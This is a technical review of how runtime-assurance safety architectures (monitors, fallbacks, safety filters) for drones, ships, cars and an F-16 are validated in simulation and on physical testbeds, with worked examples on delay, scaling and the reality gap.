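# Testing the safety architectures of autonomous machines on physical testbeds and in simulation: what the evidence can and cannot show

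## What is a safety architecture, and what would it take to validate one?

A safety architecture combines a primary controller, a monitor and a fallback, and is meant to keep an autonomous machine safe even when the controller errs. The primary controller is the capable but unverified part that normally controls the machine. The monitor checks at run time whether the machine is about to leave its safe limits. If so, it switches to the fallback, a simpler behaviour such as stopping or turning away. Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. They have applied it to road vehicles, aircraft, spacecraft, walking robots and robot arms, and the standards body ASTM has published a standard on its use in unmanned aircraft.

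Engineers use safety architectures because the most capable controllers are often the hardest to check. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), commercial aviation requires designers to show that an aircraft stays within strict safety limits under any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. Designers can seldom show this for a large neural network. A safety architecture lets them concentrate their proofs on the monitor, the switching rule and the fallback, which can be small. They still have to find out whether the assembled machine behaves as the proofs predict, so they run simulations and trials on real vehicles, many of them small and cheap.

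### How the parts work together

In every control cycle, sensors supply an estimate of the machine's state, typically its position and velocity, and the primary controller proposes a command. The monitor predicts where that command would take the machine by the next check and tests whether the fallback could still keep it safe from there. If it could, the switching rule sends the command to the motors. Otherwise, it sends the fallback's command.

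The monitor must keep the machine inside the safe set, which holds the states from which it can keep obeying every rule indefinitely. This set is smaller than the constraint set, which holds every state that breaks no rule at the moment. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, which has not yet hit anything but can no longer brake in time. Designers can compute the edge of the safe set beforehand, though the computation becomes intractable for complicated machines. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback forward at every cycle and check that the path breaks no rule and ends somewhere safe, for instance at rest. Simulating on board copes better with changing surroundings, but the forecast gets less accurate the longer the recovery manoeuvre lasts.

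A safety architecture also needs a rule for handing control back to the primary controller. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes a surveillance drone whose fallback takes over if any command could take the drone out of the safe region within two checking periods. The primary controller resumes once the drone is well inside that region again. On one test route, the primary controller alone took 10 seconds and could hit obstacles, the fallback alone took 24 seconds, and the two together took 14.

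### The main forms

This all-or-nothing switch is the Simplex architecture. It dates from the 1990s and is so widespread that *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues, uses "runtime assurance" to mean Simplex. More recent work, such as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), extends the pairing from control to perception.

An enforcer is a small component that intercepts commands on their way to the motors. The standard example is a geofence, a virtual boundary that a drone must not cross. De Niza, Andersson and Moreno, in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, define a set of "enforceable" states, from each of which at least one command keeps the drone in the set. Their enforcer passes any command that keeps the drone in the set and replaces any other with a safe one. They add a temporal enforcer that issues a default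 command, such as hovering, if the software still hasn't delivered one just before the deadline.

A safety filter adjusts the primary controller's command as little as possible. Let $d$ be a drone's distance from the fence, $v$ its speed towards it, $a$ its maximum braking and $u$ the commanded acceleration towards the fence. Then $h = d - v^2/2a$ is the distance that would be left after a full stop. The filter picks the $u$ closest to the primary controller's command, subject to $\dot h \geq -\gamma h$, so the less spare distance is left, the more slowly it may shrink. The constant $\gamma$ sets how early the filter steps in. The constraint simplifies to $u \leq a(\gamma h/v - 1)$. For a drone at 10 m/s that can brake at 4 m/s², with $\gamma$ at 1 per second and no delay, the filter forbids further acceleration at 22.5 m from the fence, requires gentle braking of 1 m/s² at 20 m and full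 braking at 12.5 m. A Simplex switch would do nothing until 12.5 m and then brake as hard as it could. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that a modified F-16 has flown with a filter of this family.

Researchers disagree about which design causes chatter, meaning abrupt flicking between commands. Hobbs and colleagues attribute it to the switch and count smoothness among the filter's advantages. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, list chatter among the filter's drawbacks, along with the need to solve an optimisation problem on board. They object to Simplex because it restricts the primary controller to operating where engineers have certified that the fallback can recover. Both accounts of chatter are probably right for some implementations.

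An architecture can also reduce a component's authority in stages. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a taxiing aircraft that steers by a neural network's estimate of the centreline's position. The architecture has three commands: normal, slow and halt. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft makes fewer needless stops on the runway. Cofer also questions whether engineers can define a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the component they guard, a doubt that applies to every form of the architecture.

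### Verification, validation and the assumptions between them

Verification determines whether a system meets its specification, and validation determines whether it is safe in the conditions of use. For a geofence, verification can show that the enforcer commands a stop whenever the calculated stopping distance exceeds the distance left to the boundary. Validation has to establish whether the calculated distance matches the actual stopping distance in conditions such as a gusting tailwind and a weak battery.

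Slagel and colleagues used a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a mathematical proof, to verify that the Simplex pattern is safe while treating the primary controller as a black box. Their rule splits the safety claim into three conditions to prove. The machine must start safe. While the primary controller is in charge, the machine must stay safe, and whenever the monitor trips, it must be in a state that the fallback can handle. From any such state, the fallback must keep it safe. In an example with one drone following another, the proof also revealed a limit on how long the monitor may wait between checks.

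All of this mathematics is about a model. According to *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025), a guarantee that holds for the model also holds for the machine if the assumptions hold for this model paired with this machine in this environment. The paper extracts 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions from 104 others, which often underspecify their assumptions about sensing and perception. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) finds, for example, that classical safety filters implicitly assume the machine perceives its whole surroundings. Excessive perception latency can also invalidate a filter's guarantee, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field.

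The drone software of Desai and colleagues came with a safety theorem that assumes the fallback runs on schedule. In 104 hours of simulated flight, the fallback averted a potential failure 109 times, but the drone still crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had ordered the switch to the fallback, but the computer did not run it soon enough for the drone to recover. The crashes do not contradict the theorem, because its assumption did not hold. The team believes that a real-time operating system, which runs tasks to guaranteed deadlines, would prevent such crashes.

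Testing a proven architecture therefore largely means testing its assumptions about dynamics, sensing and timing. A simulator can expose a false assumption only if it isn't built on the same assumption. The 34 crashes appeared in simulation because the software's scheduling was real. If the simulator and the monitor had both used the same wrong figure for the drone's braking, no number of simulated hours would have revealed the error.

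### What a validation has to establish

Validating a safety architecture requires showing that the monitor detects danger, that it does so in time, that the fallback can keep the machine safe starting from the state in which it takes over, and that needless interventions are rare enough for people to leave the system on.

Detection depends first on what the monitor shares with the controller it watches. If both rely on the same satellite receiver, a wrong position misleads both. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) proposes that a safety case examine shared sensors, power, processors, communication, timing and memory. Cofer's taxiing aircraft has separate monitors based on satellite positioning, computer vision and inertial sensing. A trial in which the primary controller behaves well gives little evidence about detection, so testers have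 to provoke errors. Cofer's team deliberately trained its network poorly, using only morning images, and then ran it at four in the afternoon. Testers can also use fault injection, deliberately corrupting a sensor, link or component to see how the system responds.

Whether a safety monitor detects danger in time depends partly on the computer it runs on. De Niza and colleagues flew a small Parrot drone in a laboratory, using six motion-capture cameras to locate it and a person with a game controller to stand in for an unpredictable primary controller. Their enforcer evaluated its safety formulas with a general-purpose solver, and they could not obtain a guaranteed upper bound on how long that took. Sometimes the safety check ran late, and the temporal enforcer had to keep the drone inside the fence. They also describe how one overrunning task can delay others on the same processor. Unless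 the operating system enforces a time budget, a primary controller that uses too much processor time can therefore delay the monitor that guards against it. This qualifies an advertised advantage of runtime assurance, that its guarantee holds for any primary controller.

Whether a fallback is safe depends on the machine and its situation. A rover can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft must instead circle in airspace known to be clear. The fallback for one hazard may also lead to another. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that climbs to avoid the ground and leaves its geofence. The fallback also takes over at whatever speed and attitude the primary controller has produced, so trials that start it from calm, level flight test only easy cases.

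The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 shows most clearly why a fallback must avoid needless interventions. A human pilot is the primary controller, and the fallback rolls the wings level and pulls up. The system's high-level requirements, in order of precedence, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. To learn what counts as needless, the developers had pilots dive at the ground and recover when the ground felt too close. They then decided that an automatic recovery with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not count as needless.

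This requirement is in tension with the others, because intervening later leaves less room for error. Unlike the safety proof, it also depends on the primary controller. If engineers swap in a more aggressive controller, the proof may still hold, but the monitor will intervene more often and they will have to count the interventions again.

### A worked example: the geofence

Suppose a drone flies straight at a geofence at 10 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². Once the brakes bite it needs $v^2/2a = 100/8 = 12.5$ m to stop. Before that it covers ground at full speed during the delay $t$ between measurement and response, which includes any wait for the monitor's next check. Commands for that period are already on their way, and a safety filter has no authority over them, as *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) points out. The total is

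$$D = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The drone needs 2.0 + 12.5 = 14.5 m with a delay of 0.2 s, and 0.5 + 12.5 = 13.0 m with a delay of 0.05 s.

Suppose the engineers tune the monitor in a simulator whose delay is 0.05 s, while the real drone's is 0.2 s. They set the trigger at 13.0 m, and every simulated run stops at the fence. The real drone travels 2 m before it begins to brake, crosses the fence at about 3.5 m/s and stops 1.5 m beyond it. The margin is too small, even though the enforcer's logic is correct and a proof of it would succeed for either delay.

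The mismatch is an example of the reality gap, the difference between what happens in a simulation and in the matching real situation. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, use the term "false confidence" for this outcome, in which a test passes in simulation but the real vehicle would fail. If the delays had been reversed, the simulator would have produced a false alarm, a failure that does not occur on the real vehicle.

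Delay is not necessarily the largest error. If the drone brakes at 3.5 m/s² instead of 4, the stopping distance grows by 1.8 m. An extra 5 m of margin would cover both errors at this speed, but the drone would then stop well short of the fence when nothing is wrong.

### The kinds of test

A test can expose such an error only if the relevant part of the test is real. In a software-in-the-loop test, the real control software runs in a fully simulated world. A hardware-in-the-loop test feeds simulated inputs to real computing or control hardware. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real vehicle moves while its sensors receive a simulated world. A mixed-reality test adds simulated objects to the data from real sensors on a real vehicle. In a physical trial, the vehicle, its sensors and its surroundings are all real.

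For the geofence, the first kind includes only the braking and motor delay entered into the simulator. The second adds the real delay of the hardware under test, but real braking requires a moving vehicle. The simulation also has to be interactive, so that the system's actions change what it senses next. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) criticise traditional spacecraft testing for often using pre-recorded data, which cannot show how a decision changes the vehicle's later state.

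The name of a test type, such as "vehicle-in-the-loop", is only a rough guide to which parts of the test are real. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) ran one small car through software-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed-reality and physical tests. To keep the comparison fair, they ran the driving software on a workstation every time, so even the physical tests did not measure the delay of an onboard computer. The 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore classifies a test by whether each of six components is real or simulated: the scenario, the other actors, perception, localisation, actuation, and the computer with its driving software.

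## What do testbeds and simulators reproduce, and what do they leave out?

Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish six components, which make it possible to compare platforms as different as a driving simulator and a model ship. The scenario is the fixed surroundings and the weather. The actors are the other vehicles and people, and their behaviour. Perception covers the sensors and their observations, and localisation is the machine's estimate of its own position and motion. Actuation covers the steering, brakes and throttle, and how the vehicle moves in response. Computing and control is the computer and its driving software. The review defines these components for cars, but they also fit drones and boats if the scenario includes wind and waves and actuation includes rotors, rudders and thrusters.

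In any one test, each component may be real, simulated, absent, or a mix of real and simulated, as when a virtual pedestrian is added to a real camera image. Lambertenghi and colleagues also call recordings "real", so they note separately whether a live vehicle took part. A real component can differ from the one in service. For example, a tyre on a polished laboratory floor may grip very differently from one on wet asphalt. The table shows typical arrangements, which vary between laboratories.

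| Platform | Scenario | Actors | Perception | Localisation | Actuation | Computing and control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving simulator | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated or bypassed | Simulated, often exact | Simulated | Real software on a workstation |
| Small car on an indoor track | Real, miniature | Few or absent | Real | Absent, or from cameras in the room | Real, miniature | Real |
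| Indoor drone | Real, still air | Usually absent | Often absent | From cameras in the room | Real | Real |
| Outdoor drones with a virtual target | Real | Mixed | Simulated for the target | Real | Real | Real |
| Simple ship simulator | Simulated | Absent | Absent | Simulated | Simulated, without thruster dynamics | Real software |
| Model ship in a basin | Real, miniature | Usually absent | Often absent | From cameras around the basin | Real, miniature | Real |
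| Half-scale ferry in a harbour | Real | Real | Real | Real | Real, half size | Real |
| Full-size research ship | Real | Real | Real | Real | Real | Real, with a crew aboard |

Laboratories often supply localisation from outside the vehicle. Researchers have paid little attention to localisation, and none of the studies in the review treats it as the main part of the reality gap to address. This matters for geofence monitors, which need a correct position to be useful.

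### Driving simulators, small cars and drones

The simulator that appears most often in the review is CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It provides streets, weather, traffic, simulated cameras and laser scanners, and a model of the car. It also holds the exact position of every object, and testers can pass those positions directly to the planning software instead of having it detect other road users in simulated images. This makes tests quicker. But as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out, testing a planner on idealised detections does not show how realistic perception errors would affect it. The shortcut also removes many of the errors that the monitor in a safety architecture is meant to catch.

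Simulators can also idealise time. In CARLA's synchronous mode, the simulated world pauses until the driving software sends its next command, so a monitor that takes half a second to decide performs as well as one that takes five milliseconds. Late switching, which caused all 34 drone crashes that Desai and colleagues recorded, cannot occur in this mode. According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), running a simulation faster than real time also makes it less realistic if the decision software was built to run only at normal speed.

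Small cars provide real motion at low cost. DonkeyCar is an open-source design that turns a hobby radio-controlled car into a self-driving one by adding a camera and a small computer. F1TENTH is a one-tenth-scale racing car, usually with a laser scanner. In both, a computer reads real sensors and drives real motors, so every command changes what the car senses next. Crash damage is cheap enough that testers can let a fallback fail. *Simulation to Reality* (2025), a review of testbeds for connected and automated vehicles, places these platforms between simulation and full-scale trials and calls their environment controlled and often simplified.

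Drones tested indoors typically fly in still air inside a netted room. In trials like those of de Niza and colleagues, external motion-capture cameras track the drone, so it needs neither a satellite receiver nor an onboard camera. Such a trial tests the drone's dynamics and software but barely tests perception. Outdoors, the drone has to handle wind and work out its own position.

Engineers can run the same autopilot firmware, such as PX4, in simulated and real flights. They first run it on a desktop computer connected to a flight simulator such as Gazebo, and later load it onto the drone. The simulated flights therefore use the real control software, but they include airflow, sensor noise and drops in battery voltage only as far as someone has modelled them.

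### From a model basin to a research ship

The Norwegian University of Science and Technology has platforms at almost every step between a simple simulator and a full-size vessel. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (Gezer, Moreau and colleagues, 2025) describes three simulators, a fleet of model ships, two half-scale ferries (milliAmpere1 and milliAmpere2), and the crewed research ship Gunnerus.

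The most detailed of the three simulators models waves and the forces of water on each hull, and the team uses it to develop and tune controllers. A much simpler one treats the ship as a rectangular box. To account for the water a hull must accelerate as it moves, it adds 20% to the ship's mass for forward motion and about 100% for sideways motion. It leaves out thruster dynamics, so a commanded force acts immediately. Because it has the same programming interface as the physical vessels, the team can use it to find software faults before a trial in the water. The third simulator has simplified waves and collisions but adds simulated cameras, sonar and inertial sensors.

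The basin is 32 m long, 6.4 m wide and up to 1.5 m deep, and its wave maker can produce waves up to 0.25 m in amplitude. Each model ship carries a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. A motion-capture system measures the ship's position to within 1 cm and its orientation to within 0.5°.

Gezer and colleagues ran a four-corner test, in which a vessel moves between the corners of a square, with the model ship C/S Voyager. They used the same type of position and heading controller in the box simulator and in the basin. The root-mean-square errors were:

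| Quantity | Simulation | Basin |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.062 m | 0.180 m |
| Yaw (heading) | 0.439° | 4.295° |
| Velocity | 0.031 m/s | 0.036 m/s |

The position error was almost three times as large in the basin as in the simulator, and the yaw error almost ten times as large, but the velocity error was only about a sixth larger. Comparing velocities alone would have made the simulator look accurate. The motion-capture system is too precise for measurement error to explain the differences in position and yaw.

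The missing thruster dynamics are a plausible cause. Another is the uncertain thrust model, as the team had not yet done a bollard-pull test, which measures a vessel's thrust at rest. The experiment does not separate their effects. It involved one vessel and the simplest simulator that models its motion, so it provides little evidence of how well the detailed simulator would have done. It also does not compare the model ship with the ferries or the Gunnerus.

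An error of this size could make a monitor intervene unnecessarily. Suppose an engineer set the fallback to take over when the vessel strayed from its path by more than 0.186 m, three times the simulated position error. In the basin, this limit would be about equal to the root-mean-square error, so the monitor could intervene repeatedly during a manoeuvre in which nothing was wrong. Tuning the limit in the basin would account for the thrusters, but not for the currents and traffic of a harbour. Gezer and colleagues caution that the laboratory limits exposure to the variability of real maritime operations.

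### What the laboratory supplies

Motion capture is the most valuable aid a laboratory provides. It gives accurate positions many times a second, without drift. An ordinary satellite receiver can be wrong by several metres, and its estimate can jump near tall buildings. A geofence trial with motion capture can therefore show that the monitor acts correctly on a correct position, but not what happens when the position is wrong. Small-car laboratories have similar aids. *Small-Scale Testbeds for Connected and Automated Vehicles and Robot Swarms* (2025) cites several camera-based indoor positioning systems and a pressure-sensitive surface for locating vehicles.

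A flat, clean floor gives a car nearly the same grip on every run. If the car brakes at the limit of its grip, halving the grip doubles the braking distance, and a downward slope lengthens it further. Repeating a stop a hundred times on one floor measures how consistently the car stops there, but not how much its braking distance would vary with the grip and slope of real roads. A safety margin for the road based on the spread of those results could therefore be too small.

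Laboratories also tend to have short, uncrowded radio links. *Safe Autonomy for Uncrewed Surface Vehicles Using Adaptive Control and Reachability Analysis* (2024) reports on more than 80 missions run outdoors, with boats on the Charles River in Massachusetts. The control system ran on two computers with different messaging software and no guarantee of when messages would arrive. In one experiment, the boats also shared their estimated positions over WiFi. During early tests, delays spread through the system and the boats performed poorly. The team then ran the control cycles faster where it could and made the software tolerate irregular timing. A trial with all the software on one fast machine would probably have missed these delays.

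That fast machine is often a workstation beside the track, as it was when Lambertenghi and colleagues compared types of test. If a neural network takes 10 milliseconds on the workstation and 100 on the vehicle's own computer, a vehicle moving at 10 m/s will travel 0.9 m farther before it reacts when it relies on its own computer.

The safety researcher David Woods calls the general danger Doyle's catch, after the control engineer John Doyle. With modern simulation and prototyping tools, it is fairly easy to demonstrate almost anything if the conditions are idealised enough, but it is hard to make the system robust enough to work outside those conditions. *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (Alderson and Doyle, 2010) provided the background to this warning.

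Laboratory trials are still useful despite Doyle's catch, because testers can remove the ideal conditions one at a time. They can add satellite-like errors and dropouts to the motion-capture positions, hold back radio messages, wet the floor, or move the software to the onboard computer. If the architecture fails after one of these changes, they know which condition it depended on. Going straight outdoors may reveal the same failure, but the cause is harder to find because everything changes at once.

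### How scale changes time

A model ship moves more slowly than the ship it represents, yet everything happens to it sooner. The reason is gravity, which governs waves and is the same for both. Engineers match the two vessels by giving them the same Froude number, which compares inertial with gravitational forces:

$$\mathrm{Fr} = \frac{V}{\sqrt{gL}}$$

Here $V$ is speed, $L$ is length and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Let the ship be $\lambda$ times as long as the model. Since $g$ is the same, equal Froude numbers require

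$$\frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{ship}}} = \sqrt{\frac{L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{ship}}}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda}}$$

Time is distance divided by speed, so

$$\frac{T_{\text{model}}}{T_{\text{ship}}} = \frac{1/\lambda}{1/\sqrt{\lambda}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda}}$$

A 1:25 model travels at a fifth of the ship's speed but covers only a twenty-fifth of the distance, so every event takes a fifth of the time. A roll that lasts 10 seconds on the ship lasts 2 seconds on the model. *The inertial sea wave energy converter (ISWEC) technology* (2020) derives the same relations for a wave-energy device at 1:20.

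Sensors and computers run no faster on the model than on the ship, so a delay of 0.2 seconds on the 1:25 model has the same effect as a one-second delay on the ship. If the ship's monitor will check its position 10 times a second, the model's monitor has to check 50 times a second to make as many checks per roll. A model that carries the ship's own electronics is therefore a harsher test of delay than the ship.

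With machinery, the error can go the other way. If the ship's rudder takes 10 seconds to swing across, the model's should take 2. A hobby motor that swings it across in half a second would make a fallback that relies on turning look quicker than it will be at sea.

*Development of a Hybrid Simulation and Experiment Test Platform* (2022) describes one way to use the same control software on a model and a full-size ship. Its team tested a 1:50 model in a basin at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In every control cycle, the system converted the model's measured position to full scale for the controller, then converted the controller's thrust command back to model scale. Because the controller always worked with full-scale numbers, the team could use the same algorithm and settings in simulation, in the basin and on a ship. However, events at 1:50 scale still happen about seven times faster than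 at full scale, so the controller has to respond faster in the basin.

Froude scaling also does not reproduce friction correctly. The Reynolds number compares inertial with viscous forces and is proportional to speed times length, so in the same water it is 125 times smaller for a 1:25 model. Friction therefore slows the model relatively more than the ship. William Froude knew this in the 1870s. *On the Vessel Energy Requirement Prediction From the Acceleration Stage Towing Experiments* (Wrzask, 2023) recounts how Froude estimated friction separately by measuring the drag on planks of different lengths and finishes. He scaled up only the remaining resistance, much of which came from making waves. Full-scale trials with HMS Greyhound agreed substantially with his predictions.

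Engineers can make this correction on paper after towing a model, but a model ship sailing by itself is subject to the excess friction throughout the trial. Its scaled-up stopping distance will therefore tend to be too short, which can make a fallback that relies on stopping look safer than it is. Froude's procedure also assumes a constant towing speed, but a ship's speed changes throughout an emergency stop. Wrzask set out to extend the procedure to accelerated motion.

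The same scaling applies in the air. *Real Time Local Wind Inference for Robust Autonomous Navigation* (2026) compares a small drone in a wind tunnel with the Joby S4, an electric air taxi of about 2,000 kg, at a scale of 1:32. Mass scales with the cube of length, so the drone should weigh 61 g, and the one tested weighed about 57 g. Tunnel winds of 3 to 5 m/s correspond to 17 to 28 m/s at full size. Because the drone's mass is close to the scaled value, gusts move it in a way that is representative for its size. However, the drone is not an aerodynamic copy of the air taxi, and its Reynolds number is about 180 times too small.

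### When is a small or surrogate vehicle a fair stand-in?

Researchers seldom test whether small vehicles are valid substitutes for large ones. Only one study in the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues focuses on this question. *A Survey on Small-Scale Testbeds for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), which compares 23 such platforms, lists the transition to full scale among the field's open challenges. Whether the substitution is valid depends on the claim being tested. It is valid if the property in question does not depend on the vehicle's body, or if the small vehicle reproduces that dependence in the right proportion.

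A small car with the same braking and reaction delay as a large one does not keep the parts of its stopping distance in the same proportion. A large car that drives at 20 m/s, brakes at 4 m/s² and reacts after 0.2 seconds covers 4 m before it brakes and 50 m while braking. A small car with the same braking and delay but a speed of 2 m/s covers 0.4 m and 0.5 m. Delay accounts for nearly half of the small car's stopping distance but less than a tenth of the large car's.

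The slow trial is therefore sensitive to errors in timing but hardly at all to errors in braking. If both cars actually brake at 3.5 m/s², the small one overshoots by 7 cm, which testers could easily mistake for noise, and the large one by 7 m. To reproduce the large car's stop, a tenth-scale car would have to drive at 6.3 m/s and react within 0.063 seconds. It would then stop in 5.4 m, a tenth of the large car's 54 m.

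Results about switching logic transfer much more easily to the full-size vehicle. A rover can show whether the fallback's command reaches the motors when the primary controller freezes, whether a lost radio link triggers the right response, and whether the system hands control back under the conditions its designers intended. These behaviors depend mainly on the software and the computer, so the surrogate must run the code meant for the full-size vehicle, preferably on the same kind of computer. But the software architecture of small-scale experiments only sometimes mirrors the full-scale one, according to *Simulation to Reality*.

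A failure on the rover is usually better evidence about the large vehicle than a success is. If the switching code they share deadlocks on the rover, the large vehicle has the same defect. Even if the code works on the rover, it may still switch too late for the large vehicle, which needs 54 m to stop.

A Department of Defense guidebook recommends testing on a series of increasingly expensive surrogates. A programme might start with simulated physics, then move to a small unmanned aircraft such as the RQ-23A TigerShark, then to the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft, and finally to the intended vehicle. Even a foam hobby aircraft can supply realistic position and speed data to the software under test. Because testers already know how each surrogate flies, they can more easily tell a fault in the new software from a fault in the airframe. The guidebook warns, however,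 that a surrogate may differ so much from the intended vehicle that some of its results are not meaningful.

### Real vehicles among virtual ones

Military testers combine real and simulated elements in live, virtual and constructive testing because some trials would be too dangerous or expensive if every participant were real. Live elements are real systems in real places. Virtual elements are simulated systems operated by real people, and constructive elements are simulated systems with simulated operators. The Department of Defense advises starting with mostly constructive elements and adding live and virtual ones as the system matures.

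*Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) describes a system of this kind called TACE, short for Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex Interactive Environments. A ground station generates virtual vehicles and sends their data by radio to a flying drone, whose software treats the vehicles as part of the world. TACE also has its own safety architecture. A monitor on the drone, the Watchdog, checks the flight against limits the test director set beforehand. If the drone breaks a limit, the Watchdog takes control of the autopilot from the autonomy software and carries out a fallback, such as flying to a holding point.

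For trials at Edwards Air Force Base in California, the team used Lynx drones, which are small, hand-launched aircraft. Each carried two Raspberry Pi computers, one for the autonomy software and one for the Watchdog, so that a malfunction in the first could not disable the second. Using separate computers also prevents the two programs from competing for processor time, a problem that de Niza and colleagues describe.

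In one trial, two real drones searched for a virtual ground vehicle driving round a circuit. One drone detected the vehicle and sent the position to the other, which flew over to help track it. The second drone came closer to the first than the safety rules allowed, so the Watchdog intervened, and both drones broke off and flew to separate holding points. The team ran ten scenarios of increasing difficulty, which also covered lost radio links, breaches of the aircraft's own limits (such as its maximum bank angle), and flights across a boundary or into a forbidden zone.

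The trials showed that the whole sequence from violation to fallback could work on real aircraft in real wind. Lutz and colleagues consider them a success, but do not say how often they repeated each scenario or how many interventions were late or unnecessary. The autonomy software was a general-purpose toolkit used as a surrogate, so the trials provide little evidence of how often a more capable controller would trigger the Watchdog.

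With a virtual participant, testers can run a fallback right up to the point of collision without losing an aircraft. If the second drone in that trial had been virtual, the testers could have let it fly through the first. But a virtual aircraft leaves no turbulence and reacts only as programmed.

Virtual participants also do little to test perception. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that vehicle-in-the-loop testing with their small car reduced errors in actuation but left the perception gap unresolved. In TACE, the virtual ground vehicle reached the drones as data, so no camera had to detect it. The Watchdog also received information about its surroundings over the radio link from the ground station. A drone in service without such a link would have to detect nearby aircraft with its own sensors.

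## What have tests on aircraft, drones, rovers and boats found?

Published tests of safety architectures range from 14 manoeuvres in a fighter jet to 104 hours of simulated drone flight. To compare them, readers need to know how many trials each team ran, what it compared the architecture with, and whether it tested detection, timing, the fallback or the avoidance of needless interventions.

### Guardrails on an F-16

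In September 2024, Andrew Singletary and colleagues tested a safety architecture called Guardrails on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes five flights at Edwards Air Force Base with a human pilot as the primary controller. The pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-load to test whether Guardrails would prevent it.

The fallback is a level 180-degree turn, to whichever side makes it shorter. The monitor repeatedly simulates this turn from the jet's current state $x$ over the next $T$ seconds and calculates

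$$h_I(x)=\min\Big\{h_b\big(\varphi_b(T,x)\big),\ \min_{0\le\theta\le T}h\big(\varphi_b(\theta,x)\big)\Big\}$$

Here $\varphi_b(\theta,x)$ is the predicted state $\theta$ seconds into the turn, and $h$ is the margin to the nearest limit, which turns negative when the jet breaks one. The function $h_b$ is at least zero once the turn is complete. If $h_I$ is at least zero, the jet could start turning now, break no limit on the way and finish the turn in time. The states that meet this condition form a safe set that nobody has to compute beforehand. The set is cautious because a different manoeuvre might still save the jet from some states outside it.

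A level turn at speed $V$ and bank angle $\phi$ has a radius of $V^2/(g\tan\phi)$. At 200 m/s and a bank of 60°, the radius is about 2.4 km and the pilot feels 2 g. A jet flying straight at a fence would have to start this turn slightly more than 2.4 km away, because it also needs time to roll.

Guardrails does not switch abruptly from the pilot to the fallback. It blends the pilot's command $k_d$ with the fallback's command $k_b$:

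$$k=(1-\lambda)\,k_d+\lambda\,k_b,\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max\{0,\,h_I\}}$$

$\lambda$ is close to 0 far from any limit, where the pilot flies the jet, and rises to 1 at the edge of the safe set, where the fallback has full control. The constant $\beta$ sets how early the blending becomes noticeable. Suppose the pilot commands a roll towards the fence at 30° per second and the fallback commands 10° per second the other way. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the jet still rolls towards the fence at 10° per second. At 0.75 the two commands cancel, and at 0.9 the jet rolls away at 6° per second. Blending takes less computation than a safety filter that solves an optimisation problem in every cycle, but it does not always make the smallest correction that would keep the jet safe.

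The flights covered 14 test points, planned manoeuvres with a set task. In the altitude test, the pilot pushed against a ceiling at 22,700 feet and then a floor at 18,700 feet. The jet stayed between them, and $\lambda$ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. In a geofence test, Guardrails banked the jet until it flew parallel to the fence. The pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the fence, but the fallback, which by then had nearly full authority, counteracted the commands. The hardest tests combined a fence, an altitude floor and g-limits. In one, the jet banked to 75°, almost the steepest bank possible in a level turn within the 4 g limit. In another, the pilot pushed against the limits several times over 10 minutes.

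Guardrails passed all 14 test points. In each, the jet completed its manoeuvre without crossing a fence or leaving its altitude band, while a pilot tried to fly it out of bounds. The measured g-load stayed well below what the pilot requested, but it briefly exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The team had enforced this limit by keeping the commanded g-load between 0.2 and 4 g. That is sufficient in the team's model, where the load follows the command with a lag and never overshoots, but the real aircraft responds in a more complicated way and does overshoot.

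The flights also revealed problems that a pass/fail result would not show. When the pilot kept pushing against the altitude limits, the jet bounced gently up and down as control switched between the pilot and the fallback. The team could have damped this by giving the fallback more authority, but chose to leave more with the pilot. The guardrails also began to intervene relatively far above the altitude floor. In some tests the jet lost speed rapidly, a danger that none of the limits covered. The team suggests adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

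These trials are good evidence about timing and the fallback, because the aircraft was real and the pilot deliberately put it into awkward states. They are weaker evidence about detection. The fence and the floor existed only in the software, so the monitor needed the jet's position but did not have to perceive anything. This made the tests safe, since a failure at 18,700 feet would have done no harm, but it left out perception, which is the hardest part of the job for many monitors. The team did not count needless interventions and reports no runs without Guardrails. Such a baseline would add little to the fence tests, because a pilot ordered to fly through a fence would have done so.

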